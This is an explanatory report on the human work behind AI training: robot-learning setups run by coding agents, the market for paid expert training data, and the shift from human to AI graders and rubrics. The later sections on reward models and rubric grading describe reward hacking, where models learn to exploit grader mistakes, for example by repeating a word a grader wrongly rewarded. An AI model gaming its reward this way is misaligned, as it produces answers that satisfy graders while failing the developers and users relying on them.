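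Eight times as many robots therefore made the research about 2.5 times as fast on Push-T and roughly 2.3 times as fast on pin insertion. Total robot time rose from five hours to 16 on Push-T, and from about 1.5 hours to 5.3 on pin insertion. If every doubling of the fleet cut the time by the same proportion, that proportion was about a quarter. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, notes that larger teams sometimes also reached a better final score, probably because they explored more of the possible solutions.

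Part of the shortfall comes from robots standing idle. The researchers measured robot use as the share of research time in which a robot is running an experiment, and this share fell as the fleet grew. A robot sits idle while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for a reply from the language model. In a larger team, the agents also spend more time summarizing one another's work. Some ideas presumably can't be tested until the result of an earlier one is in, even if robots are free.

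Reading one another's work also helps explain why the cost in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, grew faster than the fleet. If each of N agents reads the work of all the others, the number of readings is

N(N − 1),

which is 12 for four agents and 56 for eight. In practice, token use per minute stayed roughly proportional to the number of agents up to four and rose sharply at eight. Even if it had stayed proportional, eight agents working for 40 minutes would have used about 3.5 times as many tokens as one agent working for 90. The actual increase was larger.

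Because resets are automatic, these robots wait for software rather than for people to reset them by hand. A faster language model could shorten that delay without any change to the robots.

### The human work that remains

The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* mentions human feedback in the first stage, but people do more than give feedback. The table lists the jobs the paper describes or implies. Its middle column is an inference from how the system works.

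| Human job | When it comes round again | What the paper reports about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task and its goal | Each task | No hours |
| Building and calibrating stations | Each station, and after hardware changes | A list of equipment, but no hours |
| Providing tools and starting code | Mostly once per type of robot | No hours |
| Setting or checking safety limits | Each task | No hours |
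| Recording successes and failures | Each task | "A few minutes" |
| Judging resets and detectors | Each task, until they work | No hours or number of rounds |
| Supplying demonstrations for training | Probably each task | No count |
| Suggesting kinds of method to try | When results disappoint | One mention |
| Operating and repairing the fleet | As long as the robots run | The names of five people |

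The paper reports research time, robot use, graphics-card use and tokens, but the only human job it gives a duration for is recording examples for the detector. The reported research times cover only the second stage, so the two hours for Push-T and the 40 minutes for pin insertion exclude the work of preparing the task.

Demonstrations are easy to miss. The training software stores human demonstrations separately and mixes them into each batch of training data. The paper does not give the number of demonstrations or the time people spent on them, and scripts may have produced some of the data.

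Repairs are also hard to assess. The paper describes the fleet as running unattended, but its acknowledgments list five people for "fleet operation" and another five for supporting the experiments. Both could be true if people worked on the stations between runs. Estimating the labor per robot-hour would require a log of stoppages and visits, like the one Telrandhe and Sharma kept for their cube-moving arm.

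### When the task, laboratory or robot changes

The researchers' claim that the human effort is a one-time cost is easier to test with the costs separated. If a laboratory automates K tasks, its total human hours are roughly

B + Kh + mT,

where B is the work of building the stations and tools, h is the human work of preparing one task, m is the upkeep per robot-hour, and T is the total robot-hours. Reusing an environment does not remove h from the next task, and a larger fleet may increase the upkeep.

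The experiments fit this description, since the tasks needed different resets and detectors, and seating the graphics card also required an extra camera. The agents did carry over a written summary of the training methods that had worked for pin insertion. With this summary in its instructions, a new team of agents reached a high success rate on the graphics card, although the researchers do not report a run without it for comparison. The summary may have saved the agents some research in the second stage, but it did not provide the resets, detectors and extra camera that the new task needed.

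No figure for h is available, but Zhou and colleagues' AutoEval needed one to three hours of human effort for each new task. If *ENPIRE* needs about the same, preparing the pin insertion task takes longer than the 40 minutes eight robots then spend learning it. Twenty similar tasks would take 20 to 60 hours of human work and about 13 hours of robot research, and buying more robots would shorten only the robot research. Agents that write most of the reset code might need less human help than AutoEval did, and their tools should improve from task to task.

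Moving to a different room can also make earlier work unusable. *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot kit on real hardware in two laboratories. The kit includes an arm, standard biology equipment, basic control code, 15 recorded demonstrations per task and a file of instructions for a coding agent. It is meant for biologists, who assemble the equipment and type a request such as "Lift the bottle cap." The agent then works out how to do the task and how to tell whether it succeeded, without a separate stage of human feedback.

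The laboratories had different grippers, lighting and camera arrangements. In the second laboratory, Codex made small test movements to learn how moving the arm changed the camera images, then closed the gripper three times without catching the cap. It turned the arm and tried again. This time the fingers stopped before reaching the commanded position and met much more resistance than in an empty grip. The agent concluded that it had the cap, and then twisted and lifted it.

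The agent took 62 minutes to reach a first grasp in the first laboratory and 49 in the second, and the trials used 41 million and 23 million tokens, respectively. A neural-network policy trained on 25 demonstrations from the first laboratory worked there but failed in the second. The agent opened an incubator door only in the first laboratory. In the second, it could not align the arm reliably and stopped before making contact.

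Each of these results comes from a single adaptation, so the times may not be typical, but they suggest that an agent can take over some of the setup needed when the setting changes. Oikawa and colleagues do not report how long people spent assembling the kit, and the agent in the first laboratory relied on a printed marker that was already in place. The kit covers only equipment the researchers had already checked with the robot.

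*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces physical resets by moving practice into simulation. The system starts with one successful demonstration of a task on a real robot. It builds a simulated copy of the scene, replays the demonstration there to check the copy, and derives a success criterion from how the demonstration ended. A coding agent then practices in simulation for 100 to 320 episodes. On four real robots, the finished programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials (80%), with rates ranging from 95% for a pair of fixed arms to 33% for a humanoid.

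Three of the four robots had no demonstrations of their own. They practiced in the simulated scenes that the researchers had made for the first robot, so in this case the scenes and success criteria did not have to be remade for each robot. Each new task still needs a demonstration and a person to confirm the criterion. That confirmation changed the criterion for only one of eight tasks, putting a carton on a box. Under a loosely worded criterion for that task, a program that knocked the carton flat got a perfect score.

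Simulation can hide failures as well. When Sun and colleagues deliberately set the simulated table two centimeters too low, a cup-stacking program succeeded in 98% of practice episodes, so the agent found almost nothing to fix. In an accurate simulation, the resulting program succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time. People also still had to place the objects by hand for the 280 trials on real robots.

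Sun and colleagues criticize *ENPIRE* for needing custom resets and hours to tens of hours of physical trial and error per task. *ENPIRE* reports times in that range for Push-T, which took five robot-hours with one station and 16 with eight, but pin insertion took only about an hour and a half with one station. Sun and colleagues' system saves robot time by practicing in simulation, but it does not yet handle cloth or throwing, and it could not learn to open an unusually heavy drawer.

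The prepared environment also makes the agents more capable, as *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in simulation. The study tested coding agents on 456 difficult tasks, with information only from the robot's sensors and, in most cases, no resets. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, solved 34%. The only physical test was a demonstration in which two agents played a buzz-wire game with a robot arm.

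They then ran the same agent on 391 of the tasks with different kinds of help. Unlimited resets raised its success rate from 28% to 53%. Telling it the exact state of every object raised the rate to 45%, and providing both raised it to 68%. Resets were especially useful for precise movements. Of 91 earlier failures at such steps, the agent solved 36% with resets, compared with 21% with exact object states and 19% in a rerun with neither.

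About two thirds of the successes with resets came from attempts that began at a saved state, which let the agent retry a hard step without repeating everything before it. The physical reset for pin insertion helps in a similar way by starting each attempt with the pin above the hole. But resets would probably help less on real hardware, because a robot has to move real objects back into place and may drop them, while a simulator restores a saved state exactly.

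## Paying people for training data

Luo and colleagues could record 20 or 30 demonstrations themselves before training a robot. A company training a general-purpose language model needs far more human-made material than its staff can produce, much of it on subjects they know little about, so it buys from outside suppliers. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites market research estimating that these suppliers do 69% of all data labeling. Suppliers used to sell labels of a word or two, but they may now sell a legal problem that took a lawyer most of an afternoon to write.

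### From image labels to office work

ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers began publishing in 2009, relied on tens of thousands of people working through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Several workers voted on whether each image showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. The work took little training, and many people could do it at once.

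Language models created demand for whole answers, and for judgments about which of several answers is best. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers for the system to imitate and ranked its own answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

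Ranking yields a lot of data for each prompt. A contractor who ranks K answers has in effect compared every pair of them, which makes

K(K − 1)/2

comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model could then score any number of new answers without them. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Forty people had made a big difference to how useful the model was.

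In *你可能會是下個目標*, a magazine feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, Dzieza (2026) reports growing concern in the industry around the start of 2025 that this kind of grading produced chatbots that sounded clever but were unreliable. Programming was the exception, because software can run code and check the result. Most other professional work had no such check, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer.

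Suppliers came to sell other kinds of data alongside rubrics. Some workers write the ideal answer, known as a golden output, and some explain each step they took to reach it. Others write "stumpers", requests that a current model fails. Mercor, a large supplier, runs projects it calls world-building, in which teams of bankers or lawyers role-play an office and produce a hundred or more documents about an invented business decision. A second team uses the documents to write problems that stump a model, along with new rubrics and answers.

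Developers also buy recordings of real work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete workplace process. When the founder of one profitable app company asked a friend at the AI developer DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend suggested selling the app's data. These recordings can be expensive yet require almost no extra labor, because the users were doing the work anyway.

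Robot developers need recordings of movement. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs) lists robotics data as one of 12 kinds of work. In remote operation, a person steers a real robot through a task while software records the camera images and motor commands. Each hour of recording therefore requires a robot as well as a person, and someone has to reset the scene between takes. For the *DROID* dataset, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) had 50 people collect 76,000 demonstrations over a year, totaling 350 hours of robot activity, an average of about 17 seconds per demonstration.

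Workers can record first-person video without a robot by wearing a camera while they cook or fold laundry. Grauman and colleagues (2022) gathered more than 3,600 hours of everyday activity this way for *Ego4D*, a dataset for computer vision research. But video contains no motor commands and does not directly record how hard a hand is gripping, so developers have to estimate the movements and adapt them to a robot with a different hand. A company buying demonstrations has to choose between video, which is easier to collect in bulk, and remote operation of a robot, which produces data that a robot can use more directly.

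### One expert task from start to finish

Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, started out matching Indian engineers with American start-ups and now recruits professionals to produce training data. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese-language profile, describes a job it advertised for experts in Chinese law. Applicants needed an advanced law degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. The pay was $70 to $80 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, and Mercor expected the project to last two months. Together with Dzieza's interviews, the profile makes it possible to follow a typical task through the system:

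1. An applicant sends a résumé, takes two interviews with an AI and completes a paid trial. New recruits sign a contract, and some also go through a background check and install software that tracks their working time.
2. A writer produces a prompt, adds any files it needs and writes the rubric. Many projects also want a golden output. In one project that Dzieza describes, each task took several hours.
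3. If the project calls for stumpers, the writer tries the prompt on a model and revises it until the model fails.
4. A reviewer approves the task, returns it for edits or discards it.
5. The supplier delivers approved tasks to the developer, which uses them to test a model or train one. Experts or an AI grader score the model's answers against the rubric.
6. The developer may check whether the purchase helped by training with and without it, a comparison called an ablation.

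Buyers have good reason to run that last check. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a five-million-yuan Chinese order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan (less than 50 cents). About 5% of the data was carefully labeled and the rest was padding. Chinese developers now test suppliers one by one and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help.

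Supplier invoices don't cover the work that the developer's own staff do on training data. According to 周, the developer's researchers are usually closely involved in deciding what the data should teach and what standard it must meet, while suppliers handle recruitment, production and checking. Someone at the developer also has to run the ablations.

### What developers spend and workers earn

Each major AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-made training data, according to Lu, who cites a 2025 investigation by TIME. That figure is probably too low by now. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates in its profile *Mercor* that customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year through Mercor alone by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, according to Dzieza.

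Mercor is also the supplier with the most detailed public accounts. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That is about 3.4 times the previous year's average pace. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) adds that about two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. The gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

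The highest advertised wages are far from typical. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. AITraining.jobs found a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026, with most between $35 and $150. Pay for the same broad kind of work can also vary widely between platforms. The widest gap in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* is in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. These advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

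Mercor's payments allow a rough estimate of those hours. In May 2026 the company said it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week and had more than 30,000 active each week, an average of about $470 per person. Sacra cites earlier disclosures of average earnings above $85 an hour, which would mean five or six hours of paid work a week. At the job board's median of $50 an hour, the figure would be a little over nine hours.

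The same method gives a total for the first half of the year. Two thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, enough for 4.8 million hours at $85 an hour or 8.2 million at $50. That is the work of between 4,600 and 7,900 full-time staff. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. The estimated hours are a lot of labor, but far less than a network of that size suggests. Foody also says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. The salary figure presumably covers only its few hundred permanent staff, since contractors receive most of the company's revenue.

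Human data is still cheap next to computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, about five times TIME's figure of $1 billion for data in 2025. The gap in 2025 was probably wider, since spending on computing was growing quickly. A developer could therefore double its data budget fairly easily if it expected the data to make its training runs noticeably more productive.

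Figures for China are harder to reconcile. Z Finance puts the core Chinese budget for high-end data at no more than about two billion yuan, or $300 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American labeling firms. The lower estimate may leave out foreign purchases or simpler work. By either estimate, Chinese developers appear to spend much less than American ones.

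### Separating cost from delay

An invented example can show how the hours, the cost and the waiting time relate. Suppose a task takes w hours to write and v hours to review, everyone earns p dollars an hour, and reviewers accept a share a of the drafts. The labor cost of one accepted task is

p(w + v) / a.

If a training example takes three hours to write and one to review, pay is $100 an hour, and 70% of examples are accepted, the labor for each accepted example costs about $571. If contractors receive two thirds of what the customer pays, the customer's price is about $857.

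The formula treats every rejected draft as discarded. If reviewers instead returned the rejected 30% for an extra hour of writing and half an hour of review, and all of those drafts then passed, the labor cost would fall to $445. Repairing drafts is worthwhile here because most of the work on them is already done.

Producing 10,000 accepted tasks takes about 14,300 drafts and 57,000 hours, and costs $5.7 million. A workforce of 500 people, each working 20 hours a week, would finish in under six weeks. A more realistic example would add five paid hours of training per person, plus three weeks for recruitment, briefing and final checks, regardless of the number of people.

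| People | Weeks of writing and review | Weeks in total | Labor cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.6 | 31.8 | $5.8 million |
| 500 | 5.7 | 9.0 | $6.0 million |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 4.7 | $6.7 million |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 3.8 | $8.2 million |

Going from 100 people to 500 saves almost 23 weeks and costs an extra $200,000, while going from 2,000 to 5,000 saves six days and costs an extra $1.5 million. The hours spent on the tasks themselves are the same in every row, so a forecaster who knows only that a dataset took 57,000 hours can't tell whether it took a month or most of a year.

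A nine-week order also doesn't necessarily hold up research for nine weeks, since a developer can place many orders well in advance. Stumpers are harder to order early because writers need a model to test them on, and a problem that this spring's model can't solve may be easy for its successor. Some of the work therefore has to wait until a recent version of the model exists, although developers can shorten the wait by giving writers an early version.

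### What money cannot quickly buy

Hiring more people helps only if suitable people exist. If only 200 people were qualified to write the tasks in the example, production would take 14 weeks with each working 20 hours a week, and higher pay would shorten that only if it persuaded them to work longer hours. But small groups of specialists can be quick to find. TBPN Digest's *mercor hits 500m arr run rate in 17 months* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Foody recalled placing 25 medalists from academic Olympiads within 24 hours.

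Some knowledge also belongs to employers. Sacra suggests that banks, consultancies and law firms are unlikely to give AI labs records of how they work, because the labs could use those records to automate the firms' business. Mercor can hire their former employees instead, but those people have to reconstruct files and procedures they no longer have, which is presumably one reason for the role-played offices. Another supplier, Handshake AI, employs about 800 experts full-time, according to Z Finance. Casual labor may be a poor fit for projects that need the same people for months.

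Onboarding can be very short when the task is simple. Mercor emailed one of Dzieza's interviewees on a Sunday evening with an offer to grade chatbot conversations, and the introductory call was 45 minutes later. Harder tasks need more preparation, as well as reviewers who understand the subject. In the example above, review takes up a quarter of the hours. A project that doubled its writers without adding reviewers would accumulate unreviewed drafts.

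Time pressure can also hurt quality in ways that reviewers miss. One retail expert who wrote stumpers for Mercor saw the target time per task drop from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Assuming an hour of review per draft, that would halve the labor from nine hours to four and a half, though there would be no saving per accepted task if the acceptance rate also halved. The expert kept up by asking chatbots for ideas and then asking another chatbot to make the result sound more human. The supplier would have recorded higher productivity while the customer received less of the human expertise it was paying for.

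Bad tasks can remain even after several rounds of checking. 硅星人 notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-screened programming problems, after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share across the whole set is probably lower. Workers' identities are also hard to verify in remote work on this scale. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments at Mercor and suspected North Korean infiltration of its network.

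Secrecy also makes good work harder. Suppliers often refer to projects by code names and don't tell workers who the customer is or what the data is for. A writer who doesn't know how the customer will use an answer has to guess which details matter, and confidentiality rules limit what colleagues can tell one another. Customers still worry about leaks. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach in the spring of 2026, and that Meta had still not resumed work in July. A developer can't necessarily move a project to another supplier quickly, since the new one would have to recruit and brief its own people.

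### Who pays for flexibility

Projects can stop as suddenly as they start. Katya, one of Dzieza's interviewees, had been writing prompts and rubrics for two days when Mercor paused the project, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. *I Work in Hollywood*, on askhoma.pages.dev, describes a project on which the writer expected 20 hours of work a week for two months, or about 160 hours. The writer got 10 hours a week for two weeks, 20 hours in total, before the project ended one morning without notice.

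In the largest reported case, roughly 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor closed the project, which workers had expected to last until the end of the year, and invited them to another that paid $16. Workers told Dzieza the new job was exactly the same. Mercor called reports about the project inaccurate, and Foody later said the company's hiring materials had described it as temporary.

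Thousands of people joined the lower-paid project, which suggests that a developer can expand, stop and restart this kind of work without losing many workers, even when it cuts their pay by 24%. The estimate of five to nine paid hours a week also supports this, because if many of Mercor's active contractors would like 20 hours, the company could at least double its output without recruiting anyone. The evidence is weaker for scarce specialists. A lawyer with clients can refuse a pay cut more easily than someone whose previous job has disappeared, as had happened to many of Dzieza's interviewees.

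Workers bear some of the delay that a developer avoids. One screenwriter was told for five weeks that a project was about to start. When tasks appeared, often in the evening, workers dropped what they were doing because the supply might run out within hours. Others worked unpaid. A television producer called Chris turned off the time-tracking software while reading instructions and while finishing tasks that had run over their target time. A supplier's accounts don't include this waiting and unpaid work, so an estimate of human hours based on payments will be too low, especially where deadlines are tightest.

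### Why spending has grown as models improve

Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Changes in the work offer some support. Models that can already answer ordinary questions learn little from more easy ones, so developers pay experts for longer, harder problems. Much work also remains to be covered. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that current tests of AI agents cover 208 of 923 American occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. Mercor sells such tests and benefits if the gap looks large, but even a generous count would leave most occupations uncovered.

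However, spending could also rise for other reasons. Pay per hour goes up when a developer replaces general workers with lawyers, so spending can grow faster than the hours people work. Mercor may also have taken business from competitors, which would increase its revenue without adding to total spending. It recruited more than a thousand engineers for AI labs through Scale AI, an older supplier, before selling to the labs directly. A developer may also buy a dataset mainly because a rival has it. Z Finance argues that Chinese companies should give their researchers control of data budgets, which suggests that the people who can measure the benefit don't always make the purchases.

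The growth in spending is still reasonable evidence that human work remains useful. Developers can test what a dataset adds, have begun dropping suppliers that add nothing, and could spend the money on computing instead, so they would be unlikely to keep increasing these budgets for years with no benefit. But this does not show that models would stop improving without the purchases, or that each improvement takes more labor than the last. A developer would have to publish how many human hours it bought and how much worse its models were without them to settle that. Ablations could measure the second, but developers rarely release the results.

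In Mercor's projections, AI does more of the work behind each dataset, but the company pays people far more in total. Mercor told prospective investors that its revenue would approach $69 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 56%. At that margin, payments to contractors could be no more than 44% of revenue, down from about two thirds now. Yet 44% of $69 billion is about $30 billion, more than 35 times the rate at which Mercor paid contractors in the first half of 2026. The projection is a sales pitch, and it assumes that ordinary businesses will replace AI labs as the main customers.

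## Replacing human graders with AI feedback

AI now does much of the grading that InstructGPT's 40 contractors did by hand. A language model can produce hundreds of thousands of answers during training, and an expensive computing cluster would sit idle while people scored them one at a time. Developers have therefore moved human judgment to before and after training, where it causes less delay.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

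A person who compares two answers reports only which is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, explains the usual bridge, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

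P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting a network's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the network scored the preferred answer two points higher and 2.13 if it scored the rejected answer two points higher, so confident mistakes influence the fit most.

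Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to increase

average r − β · D(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The second term is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like the ones people compared. It may give a high score to a bad answer that is unlike those. Learning to produce such answers is called reward hacking.

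People finish comparing answers before reinforcement learning starts, so their work doesn't delay it. But the comparisons go out of date. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) points out that the language model's answers move away from those the reward model learned from, and that fitting a new reward model takes time. With human labels, it also requires another round of labeling.

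### Written principles instead of labels

The AI company Anthropic tried to do without human labels for harmful answers in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe a procedure built on 16 short written principles:

1. A model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model criticizes its reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times over. The researchers train a new model on the rewrites.
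3. The new model gives two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one, again according to a random principle.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices and run reinforcement learning as before.

The third step produced 182,831 comparisons with no human labels. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provoking prompts. Crowdworkers also made about 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

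The method saved waiting time as well as labor. An earlier Anthropic assistant often dodged sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. To correct that with human labels, a developer has to write new instructions and collect a new dataset, but with AI feedback they can edit a principle and rerun the labeling. When overtrained models became too harsh and added stock reassurances to most replies, Bai and colleagues reworded the principles, which seemed to help.

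Writing the principles is setup labor, and it has become more elaborate. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc for research. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has two lead authors, many contributors and outside reviewers, and also credits "several Claude models". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to create training data and rank responses.

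Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether AI labels produce as good a model as human labels. They trained models on human or AI preferences and asked people to compare the outputs. The judges split evenly between the two on summaries and almost evenly on helpful dialogue. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

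Yet the reward models fitted to AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On summaries they were right 74% of the time, compared with 79% for those fitted to human labels. An AI grader's agreement with people is therefore an imperfect guide to how good the trained model will be.

### Rubrics written by experts or models

A general principle can't tell a grader whether a medical answer includes the right warning. A rubric written for that question can. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data supplier Scale AI, turn a rubric into a reward like this:

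reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

A grader model sets cⱼ to 1 if the answer meets criterion j and to 0 otherwise. The researchers set the criterion's weight, wⱼ, to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two earns 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66.

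The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question. For 20,000 questions, that makes 320,000 answers in a single pass. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, so grading those answers takes between 2.2 and 6.4 million separate judgments. An expert can write each rubric once and leave those judgments to software.

Writing good rubrics takes preparation, though. The rubric writers for *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) had to score 90% on a quiz about the guidelines and attend two 45-minute training sessions, and the researchers audited a tenth of the finished work. Training for other annotation work can take much longer. The largest cost of the video-captioning project in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) was training new annotators, which typically took 1.5 to 3 months of paid time.

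Models can also write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained the same model with different kinds of reward and scored each version on 1,000 conversations held out of training.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
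| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that the model wrote from a reference answer were about as useful as human-written ones. The expert's job is then to write or approve a good answer. Even without a reference, model-written rubrics produced about three quarters of the improvement that human-written ones did, and the models that wrote them are now well behind the best.

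Model-written rubrics compare less well with expert ones on harder cases. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which superficial qualities could mislead a grader, and found that model-written rubrics lagged well behind expert ones. *RUBAS* (2026) reports that human revision made rubrics stricter, mainly by tightening criteria that were too lenient or vague. But in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders who had first written their own rubrics rated all the automatic ones acceptable or mainly acceptable. A rubric can look acceptable and still lack the criterion that decides a difficult case, so reviewers may need to know the subject as well as rubric writers do.

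### How closely AI graders match people

An AI grader can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with one another. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compared finished work on 220 tasks. For *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two team members judged 50 pairs of answers for each of two tasks. The *MKA* (2026) benchmark restricted the comparison to objective requirements, such as whether a calculated value was within tolerance.

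| Study and material | AI with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval*, professional work | 66% | 71% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 72% and 76% | 80% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 66% and 78% | 60% |
| *MKA*, objective criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The type of question affects agreement far more than whether the grader is a person or a model. With only 50 pairs, each of Banerjee and colleagues' figures has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points, so the AI grader's apparent advantage on summaries may be chance. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a much larger medical comparison, with 29,511 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. The AI grader matched individual physicians slightly better than they matched one another, scoring 0.698 against 0.672 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

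The difference in cost is much larger. Each *GDPval* comparison took an expert over an hour, which would cost more than $50 at the median rate AITraining.jobs found. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a simpler human-labeled pair costs about $1.30. Their AI-labeled pairs cost one to two cents each, including generating the conversation and taking 32 votes on the better answer.

They also trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare human and AI data at different budgets. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, AI data did at least as well as human data. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human pairs, human data beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. An AI judge scored all of these models and may share some preferences with the AI grader. Human data also varied in quality, and training on preferences inferred from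 Reddit votes made the models worse.

### What a random recheck can find

Suppose an AI grader is wrong on 5% of 100,000 items, and people recheck 2,000 at random. They should find about 100 of the 5,000 mistakes. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01,

so they can estimate that the grader is wrong on 4% to 6% of all items. They can also tell whether it is usually too generous or too strict. At $1.30 an item, the recheck costs $2,600, compared with $130,000 for having people grade everything. If each item takes an expert an hour, it adds up to a year's work for one person, though a team could do it while training continues.

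The recheck can miss rare mistakes. If a flaw affects k of the 100,000 items, the chance that the recheck includes none of them is about 0.98^k.

| Items with the flaw | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 5% |

Twenty wrong grades hardly matter in a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning an undeserved reward makes similar answers more common. If the share of answers with a given flaw doubled with each round of training, it would grow from 0.02% to about 20% after ten rounds.

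In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, reversing the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions reduced a model's final accuracy only from 76% to 72%, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a different experiment, the grader wrongly approved any answer containing a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%.

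Something similar happens with rubrics. In another Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong grader and checked both graders against a panel of three leading AI models. Before training, the weak grader disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria. During training, the share of criteria it marked as newly met that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common grading mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

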